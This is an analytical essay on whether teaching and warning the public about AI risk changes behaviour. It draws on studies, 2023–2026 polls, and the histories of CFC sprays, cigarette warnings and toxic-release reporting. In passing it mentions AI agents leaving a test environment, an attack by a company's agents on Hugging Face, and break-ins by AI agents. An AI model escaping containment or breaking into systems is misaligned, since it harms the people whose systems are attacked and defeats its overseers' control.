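A course devoted to AI's dangers might teach people a lot without changing what they do. DARE, a programme in which police officers taught American schoolchildren about drugs, is a discouraging precedent. When Ennett and colleagues combined eight careful evaluations in 1994, they found that it raised children's knowledge by 0.42 standard deviations but reduced drug use by only 0.06. (A standard deviation measures how much individuals typically differ, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small.)

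Safety training at work has a better record. Robson and colleagues reviewed randomised trials in 2012 and found strong evidence that training changed how workers behaved, but not enough evidence that it reduced injuries or illness. Watts and colleagues found in 2017 that research ethics courses for scientists had a moderate benefit on average. But studies of these courses mostly measure outcomes such as how well people reason about ethical problems, not whether they later break the rules.

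The difference between DARE and workplace training makes some sense, because an employer can teach a specific procedure, such as wearing a harness, and then check whether people follow it. By that logic, developers' staff would benefit more from practising how to report an agent that has left its test environment than from a lecture on extinction. They would also need managers who act on the reports. When the gene-splicing laboratory broke federal rules in 1977, colleagues who knew about the breach kept working with the results.

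*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) reports a small trial of a way to teach people about those harms. Some participants read stories about the technology, others read and discussed them, and a control group did neither. Participants then named harms, which the researchers sorted into 17 types.

In the control group, three types of harm (damage to health, loss of a service or benefit, and loss of privacy) made up 79% of the answers. The researchers measured variety with Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more types. Entropy was 2.33 in the control group, 2.93 among readers and 3.70 among those who also discussed the stories, equivalent to answers spread evenly over about five, eight and 13 types. Discussion seems to have helped people notice political and cultural harms that the control group never mentioned.

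This is good evidence that a lesson can make people aware of more things that might go wrong, but it does not show that they would remember the lesson a year later or use AI differently.

### Experiments with warnings

In a study published in 2025, Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, as critics of the 2023 pause letter had feared. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits.

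The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which is strong evidence against the idea that a person has a fixed amount of worry to divide between risks. In all the experiments, people were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not settle how governments and funders behave, including which risks get money, expert attention and regulation. A legislature has limited time, so a committee that spends a month on extinction might postpone a bill on discrimination even if its members care about discrimination as much as before. The paper cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

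The experiments also measured reactions to headlines, and worry is only the first step from warning to action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) find little strong evidence that prominent warnings since ChatGPT's release have increased public interest in regulating AI. They think that talking to the public directly about extinction may be a poor strategy, partly for psychological reasons, and recommend that campaigners focus on more concrete harms.

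Turnout at meetings about data centres fits the argument that concrete messages recruit more people. The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* notes that so many people came to local meetings about data centres that the meetings had to move outdoors, while far fewer came to the largest AI safety protest. Residents can see a data centre, and a council can refuse it permission. But many opponents may be thinking about their water or electricity bills and might be happy for a company to train the same model in another state, so concrete messages may recruit people to a cause other than AI safety.

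### What Americans say about slowing AI

Since at least 2023, more Americans have wanted AI development to slow down than to speed up. The four polls in the table come from Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

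| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Policy Institute, 2023** | Slow AI development down, or speed it up | 72% to 8% |
| **Axios Harris, 2025** | Get AI right even if progress is slower, or advance quickly despite errors | 77% to 23% |
| **Fox News, December 2025** | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| **AP-NORC, October 2026** | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slowly | 64%, 27% and 8% |

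The wording of each poll affects what its result shows. Few people would choose to rush and make errors, so the Axios Harris result is unsurprising. Fox News gave its respondents a reason to prefer speed by mentioning China, and most still chose caution. AP-NORC asked only what people thought of the pace, without offering a policy to change it.

Because the questions differ, we cannot tell from the figures whether support has risen or fallen. But the figures show that a large majority wanted slower development well before the incidents and warnings of 2026, so those events cannot have created most of that support.

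Wanting AI to slow down is also different from wanting it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, in which very few wanted to stop AI development completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Both views are compatible with a modest American slowdown or a pause that China joins, but would be hard to reconcile with a long American pause while Chinese developers kept working.

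Support for a slowdown is easy to express and may not affect how anyone votes. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half gave that importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. But people could rate every goal highly without choosing between, say, controlling AI and lower prices, so the poll does not show how many would change their vote over AI control.

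Candidates may feel little pressure partly because voters who want a slowdown have no obvious party to reward. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either party would do better. Fox News' respondents also disagreed about who should be in charge, with 28% choosing the industry itself, 26% the states and 24% Congress. Party differences are moderate, with about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans telling AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

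People worry most about familiar dangers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll that asked which consequences of AI's growth were a high risk. Of those polled, 73% named hacking, 65% lost jobs, 62% people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% greater inequality. Human extinction came last, but 33% called it a high risk. That is a large share for such an outcome, though "high risk" could mean a 5% chance to one person and a 50% chance to another.

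### Objections to compulsory risk education

Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. If a government made every child learn that advanced AI would probably kill them, it would be teaching a contested forecast as fact to pupils who cannot leave the lesson. A government's aims can also shape what schools teach. China's action plan, for example, makes building national strength a goal of AI education and calls for AI models to deliver "ideological and political education".

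A school can teach a controversy without taking a side. *Lesson plan exploring existential risk and AI* (Michaelsen, 2025) asks students to mark the ethical dilemmas, historical comparisons, and rhetorical techniques that create urgency or scepticism in an article about AI risk. A student could finish that lesson less worried than before. Leaving the subject out also influences students' opinions, particularly where the rest of the course presents AI as a route to a good job.

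Frightening people may also leave them feeling helpless. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver in the AP-NORC poll, expects self-driving trucks to threaten his job and has thought about machines turning on people. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. Telling him more about the danger would not help much unless he also learned of something he could do. Staff and officials have an advantage because their training can include a procedure to follow.

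People might also tire of repeated warnings. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years even as such warnings increased. The survey does not show that the warnings caused the decline. People may have become used to AI by using it every day, or started to worry more about their jobs. The 2026 American polls asked different questions, so they do not directly contradict the survey, but they make it hard to argue that the public has stopped caring about human control.

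A more practical objection is that companies may end up writing the syllabus. Under Article 4, developers largely decide what their own staff learn about risk. China's action plan encourages businesses to create AI courses for the public and to help design training for skilled workers. A developer might teach people to check a chatbot's answers, which makes its product more useful, but leave out whether it should build the next model. Schools could instead start from a published framework. *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (Rowe, 2026) presents an international one that aims to strengthen critical thinking and ethical awareness. But it also aims to help teachers bring AI into their classrooms, so a school that wanted to teach about catastrophic risk would probably have to add much of the material itself.

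The suspicion that the 2023 extinction statement was marketing also applies to lessons that rely on developers' warnings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the claim that talk of extinction has increased hype and investment, and offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and faster development then made more people worry about extinction. This is plausible for the industry as a whole, but it does not rule out that some companies issue warnings as marketing. Teachers could address the suspicion by including developers' warnings among the texts that students analyze, and asking who wrote each one and what they stood to gain.

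## Whether public awareness changes what developers do

Most Americans wanted AI development to slow down about three years before OpenAI and Anthropic paused any of it, so public worry alone does not stop a training run. It has to lead to action by people who can deprive a developer of money, staff or the legal freedom to continue.

| Who could act | Pressure on a developer | What would have to be true for it to slow development |
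|---|---|---|
| **Customers** | Cancelling, switching or refusing to upgrade | Their money does not simply go to another frontier developer |
| **Recruits and staff** | Refusing jobs, resigning or bargaining over safety | They are hard to replace and do not join a rival |
| **Investors and insurers** | Withholding money or charging more for it | They expect to bear much of the cost of a disaster |
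| **Courts** | Damages and orders to stop | Victims can prove who harmed them, and damages exceed the gain from speed |
| **Lawmakers** | Taxes, fines and bans | The law limits development itself and covers the main rivals |

A developer can often satisfy these groups by improving safety without slowing development. For example, a business customer that asks for better monitoring may get it along with a more capable model.

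### Aerosol sprays before the ban

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the propellant in many sprays, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. They called for a boycott and ban of products such as CFC hairspray and deodorant, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

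The aerosol industry attacked the two chemists but then split. By its own account, the household products company SC Johnson announced on 17 June 1975 that it had removed the gases from all its production lines. Gillette and others followed, and the companies that had switched advertised against CFC sprays. The federal government did not yet require the change. According to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a federal task force put off a decision on regulation that June, though Oregon became the first state to ban the sprays.

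World use of these gases had been growing by about 10% a year, but it fell by about 15% from 1974 to 1975. The environmental policy magazine Resources attributed the fall to bad publicity. The entire fall took place in the United States, which accounted for about half of world use, so American use must have dropped by roughly 30% in a year. A recession may explain some of the drop.

CFC releases from aerosols fell 41%, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). Customers and companies therefore made a large cut before the ban started, but not entirely on their own initiative. In late 1976, federal agencies announced plans for a phase-out. In 1977 they ordered warning labels, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission described as a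 way to encourage people to cut back in the meantime.

It helped that CFC sprays were easy to replace. Other propellants were cheaper, though some were flammable, and a mechanical pump worked for many products. It also helped that the most influential customers were companies. DuPont was the world's largest CFC producer, and when SC Johnson and other large manufacturers switched, they put as much as 25% of its CFC business at risk, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

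Shoppers did not always return to products after companies had fixed them. Healthcare Packaging reports a packaging consultant's claim that the ozone scare shrank the American aerosol market by a third. He said customers still felt guilty about buying spray cans about 26 years after manufacturers had removed the ozone-damaging gases.

Public interest also faded once the sprays had changed, and by the mid-1980s the growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the fall in aerosols. Most of Europe kept using CFC sprays, and Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost about 20% of the world market because of the ban.

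In 1975 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. In the early 1980s, when the evidence looked weaker, it stopped funding research on replacements because customers would not pay more for them. In 1986, after scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, DuPont changed its position and supported international limits, which countries agreed to in Montreal in 1987. By the time it changed its position, it expected strict American rules anyway. It also expected replacements to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs, but only if governments restricted CFCs. Public alarm had ended the uses of CFCs that were easy to give up, but ending the harder ones required a treaty.

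### Cigarette labels, taxes and lawsuits

American cigarette packs first carried a warning in 1966. The original proposals mentioned cancer, heart disease and death, but tobacco companies got the text reduced to "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". They also persuaded Congress to stop states and cities from requiring their own warnings, according to *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention* (Popova, Massey and Giordano, 2024).

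In 1981 the Federal Trade Commission concluded that the cigarette warning label was abstract, outdated and overexposed, according to *Young Adults' Perceptions of Cigarette Warning Labels*. Congress then required four warnings that were more specific, and these have not changed since 1985. According to *Public attitudes toward larger cigarette pack warnings*, they cover about 10% of the pack, on one side, and smokers often miss them. A pack-a-day smoker could see such a label more than 7,000 times a year.

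Popova and colleagues conclude that large picture warnings combined with plain cigarette packaging change behaviour as well as beliefs. But *Effects of cigarette package colors and warning labels* reports that American trials of graphic warnings found more people quitting after four weeks and no such effect after three months.

*The Brazil SimSmoke Policy Simulation Model* compares warnings with other measures. Brazil raised cigarette prices, restricted smoking indoors and adopted strong warnings, among other policies. The model estimates that by 2010 these policies together had made the share of adults who smoked 46% lower than it would have been under the policies of 1989.

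| Policy acting alone | Estimated cut in smoking by 2010 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher prices** | 27.1% | 21.2% to 32.5% |
| **Marketing restrictions** | 7.7% | 3.9% to 11.4% |
| **Smoke-free places** | 7.6% | 3.9% to 11.3% |
| **Help with quitting** | 5.5% | 1.3% to 24.8% |
| **Health warnings** | 4.4% | 2.2% to 6.5% |
| **Media campaigns** | 3.5% | 1.8% to 5.3% |

Price had about six times as much effect as warnings. These figures partly reflect assumptions, because models of this type take the strength of each policy as an input. The American version, *US Nicotine Vaping Product SimSmoke Simulation Model*, assumes that a 10% price rise cuts smoking by 6% among 14- to 17-year-olds and by 1% among people aged 35 to 64. Adjusted for inflation, the average price of a pack in the US rose from $1.75 in 1993 to $6.60 in 2019.

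Smoking bans also came late. *Stuck in Neutral* reports that no state had a comprehensive ban in 2000 and that 26 had one by 2014. The bans protect non-smokers, but the evidence that they reduce smoking itself is mixed, according to *Price Policy and Taxation as Effective Strategies for Tobacco Control*.

Lawsuits took even longer to have much effect. In 1998, 32 years after the first label, the largest cigarette companies settled with 46 states. They agreed to pay more than $200 billion over 25 years and to limit their advertising, and they raised prices to help cover the cost. Six years earlier, in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court had held that the federal labelling law blocked some claims that companies had failed to warn smokers. A compulsory warning about AI could similarly protect developers from some lawsuits, unless the law also keeps them liable.

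Warnings about smoking may still have helped indirectly, because voters who know that it kills are more likely to accept taxes and bans. This effect is hard to separate from the influence of doctors, campaigners and the medical evidence.

### Naming the polluters

In 1986 Congress required American manufacturers to report each factory's releases of listed toxic chemicals every year. The reports went into a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory, which did not limit what a factory could release. Yet reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999, according to *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001).

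In 1985 Representative Henry Waxman estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and companies called the figure paranoid. When companies first reported their own releases, the total was 2.7 billion pounds, which surprised almost everyone.

Newspapers and campaigners published lists of the worst polluters, and the executives who acted mostly wanted to get off the list before the next one came out. They changed cleaning routines and swapped chemicals, which was quick and fairly cheap. Total releases fell by 37% in the first five years but by only 10% in the next five. The lists ranked companies by pounds released, regardless of how poisonous each chemical was, so a company could move down them without protecting anyone's health.

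Some of the improvement came only from changes in how factories reported their waste. A factory could call a process recycling one year and, the next year, call the same process a kind of recovery that it did not have to report. One study cited by Graham and Miller found that such changes made up half of the reported reductions in waste from 1991 to 1994. That share can't be applied directly to the 46%, because the study covered a shorter period and a broader category than releases. Accounting changes could also make the figures worse, as when paper mills adopted a new way of estimating their methanol emissions.

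Outside measurements give more reason for doubt. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared companies' reports with government air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always show up in the air. They also checked the first digits of the reported numbers. In many sets of real measurements, 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the least common, but the reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, so companies may have been guessing or deliberately misreporting. The lead figures later became more accurate, according to Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*.

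Even the real reductions were not all due to disclosure. The Clean Air Act of 1990 brought new controls on toxic air emissions, and air releases fell by 61%. *What we Know About What we Know About Toxic Polluter Behavior* warns that researchers cannot remove the law's influence just by leaving out the regulated chemicals, because a factory that changes its process to meet one rule may release less of other substances too. A few plants could also have a large effect on the totals. Three paper mills accounted for 40% of the fall in releases to rivers and lakes, and one of them had closed.

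Still, disclosure probably had some effect. In 1998 a campaign group put the data on a website where people could look up their neighbourhood, and almost immediately the head of the chemical industry's trade association told members they would have to make further cuts. He would have had little reason to say so if publicity did not matter to them.

### What the three cases had in common

Pressure seems to work best when a cheap substitute exists and people can see who is to blame. Whether buyers bear the harm themselves matters less than one might expect. Smokers bear most of the harm from smoking, but they kept buying cigarettes because nicotine is addictive. People who used aerosol hairspray shared the damage to the ozone layer with everyone else, and many gave it up because a pump cost them almost nothing. The toxic chemicals mainly threatened people living near the factories, whether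 or not they bought the products.

The obvious substitute for one company's best frontier AI model is another company's best model. The equivalent of a pump spray would be an older or smaller model that does the same job without a new frontier training run. Many customers might find one good enough, and if enough of them declined to upgrade, the next run would earn less. But businesses that buy AI face a smaller version of the developers' own race, because a law firm that stays with last year's model, for example, may lose clients to a firm that upgrades.

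The public can sometimes easily see who is to blame, as after the Hugging Face attack, when everybody knew whose agents had done it. A risky training run inside a company is much harder to see, and no product has a label showing how it was trained. Regular reports from embedded evaluators could provide this information if they covered every company in the same format, as the toxic-release reports did. Developers would then try to improve whatever number the reports contained. If the reports counted break-ins by AI agents, for example, a company might start classifying some of them as faulty tests to lower its count.

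### How strong the evidence is for AI

The grades below separate safer practices from slower development, because the evidence for the first is better.

| Route | Record in the older industries | AI: safer practices | AI: slower development |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Customers** | Strong for aerosols, weak for cigarettes | Weak | Very weak |
| **Recruits and staff** | Little bearing | Weak to moderate | Weak |
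| **Investors and insurers** | Little bearing | Weak | Very weak |
| **Courts** | Moderate for cigarettes, after decades | Weak | Very weak |
| **Lawmakers** | Strong for cigarettes and CFCs | Moderate | Weak so far |

If a tenth of OpenAI's subscribers moved to Anthropic in protest, OpenAI would have a reason to change, but the two companies together would have as much money as before. A boycott would slow frontier development only if people spent less on frontier models overall, or if customers all rewarded the company that held back. Amodei says customers sometimes push rivals to copy a safety practice, but he gives no example or figures.

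Large business customers are more likely than individual subscribers to change what developers do. SC Johnson could change its own production lines without persuading millions of people to read a paper on atmospheric chemistry. Similarly, a bank or software company that spends heavily on AI could make its contract depend on an outside safety review. It would have less reason to insist on a pause, because that would delay the product it was paying for.

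Amodei says that when a few recruits tell rival developers they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, the rivals' interest in that practice grows "almost without fail." He compares this effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because it happens through many separate decisions.

The mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers can choose between employers, and companies do not like losing them. But Amodei is describing his own company's influence. Recruits may also mention safety because it is more polite than mentioning pay or a better manager. A fair test would compare when recruits praised a practice with when rivals adopted it, and include the practices that rivals ignored. Rivals may instead have adopted safety frameworks because of the promises they made in Seoul, or because they expected laws to require such frameworks.

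Competition for researchers may also give companies more reason to publish safety policies than to pause. A company with a safety policy can still offer researchers the chance to build the next model, but one that pauses for a long time might lose ambitious staff. Amodei adds that the effect is stronger for the leading company, and acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A company that relies on this kind of influence therefore has a reason to keep competing for the lead.

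Staff who leave can attract attention. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to UA.News. Amodei published his first essay on pacing soon afterwards, but he attributes his change of mind to other causes, and he had already signed the employees' letter in July. A large company loses little work when one person resigns. The letter's signatories could disrupt a training run if they acted together, but signing a letter is a much smaller step than refusing to build the next model.

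Staff may also lose some of this leverage. AI already speeds up Anthropic's research considerably, and the more of the work it does, the less a company loses when employees walk out. Employees who want to use their leverage should probably do so soon.

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November share listing, so it still had ample money to continue after months of incidents and warnings. Investors may have wanted a discount for the danger, but the sum raised is not enough to tell whether they did.

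Investors have limited reason to worry about a catastrophe because a shareholder can lose only what the shares are worth, even if the company does far more damage. Investors who own shares in several developers might prefer all of them to slow down, since they would lose money in a disaster whichever company caused it, but they would also profit from faster development.

Insurers have more reason to care, because they pay for accidents, but their premiums may be too low to change what developers do. Suppose an insurer estimates a 1% chance that a developer's agents will cause $10 billion of damage in a given year. The expected loss is $100 million, or about 0.12% of what Anthropic raised in November. A premium of that size might lead to better monitoring that justifies its cost, but it is unlikely to persuade a company to skip a generation of models. No insurer could pay the claims from the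 worst disasters, so premiums can't reflect them.

Lawsuits over AI accidents should be quicker than the tobacco cases, because someone whose computers an AI agent has broken into can identify the culprit more easily than a smoker could prove which company caused a cancer. However, courts mostly act after the harm, and a developer that expects to earn hundreds of billions of dollars may treat damages for a break-in as a cost of doing business. To change that developer's behavior, the threatened damages have to be very large, or a court has to order the company to stop.

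Courts can also discourage pauses. In September 2026, subscribers sued four AI companies, accusing them of agreeing to slow down. If the subscribers win, a company that pauses with its rivals could face more legal risk than one that doesn't pause.

States have passed laws on frontier developers and companion chatbots as public concern has grown, but none of these laws limits how capable a model may become. They also came well after most Americans had told pollsters they wanted slower development. The delay makes it hard to separate the influence of public opinion from that of individual legislators, campaigners and the companies whose policies the laws copied.

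A small episode in October 2026 is more direct evidence that exposure can change a company's conduct. UA.News reports that after someone leaked a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, one of the company's top lobbyists publicly promised to revise it, including on whether federal rules would override state ones. The next month Amodei argued that states should be free to pass stricter laws. Tobacco companies had won a similar fight over state warnings in 1965, when the public was paying less attention to the clause overriding state rules than to the warning label. However, Anthropic changed only the legislation it asked for and did not change how fast it built models.

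Lawmakers still have the best record of the five groups. Taxes reduced smoking more than warnings did, and DuPont supported limits on CFCs partly because it expected American regulation anyway. A developer that expects a strict law may similarly prefer to help write one that also binds its competitors. This could slow AI only if voters cared enough to reward politicians who limit development, and if the law required more than disclosure.

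### When a warning attracts business

Warnings can also make a product more appealing. Popova and colleagues report that when some companies began selling synthetic nicotine to avoid American tobacco rules, a few altered the warning label to advertise the synthetic nicotine. They also describe an experiment with hypothetical cannabis products, in which non-users were more likely to choose a product with a picture warning about driving than one with no warning. The researchers suspected that the picture was a novelty or was not frightening enough.

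AI executives face a stronger version of this problem, because the abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones customers want. A bank can use a model that finds unknown security flaws to protect its systems, and a thief can use it to break into them. When a developer warns that its model has this ability, both potential users learn about it. Spray makers had an easier task because they could warn people about CFCs and sell them CFC-free cans, whereas an AI developer that warns about frontier models is usually selling one.

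There is better evidence that warnings about AI attract rival developers than that they attract money. Amodei says that his concern about AI's risks, together with his belief that careful developers could reduce them, ultimately led to the founding of Anthropic. Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and started xAI the same year. Concern about AI's dangers did not stop either man from starting a competing company. Neither case proves that the warnings caused him to do so, since Amodei also wanted AI's medical benefits and Musk had commercial reasons to compete.

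It is harder to show that frightening language attracts investors. Anthropic's record listing followed months of public warnings, but it also followed better models and rapid commercial growth, which could explain the demand on their own.

Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, economists could compare how the price moves after a warning with how it moves after a new model or a large contract, allowing for changes in the rest of the market. Amodei's November essay would be a poor test because he warned about the technology, asked for regulation and delayed a training run on the same day. A warning that came with no other news would be more informative, particularly if the shares of rival developers or chipmakers rose as well.
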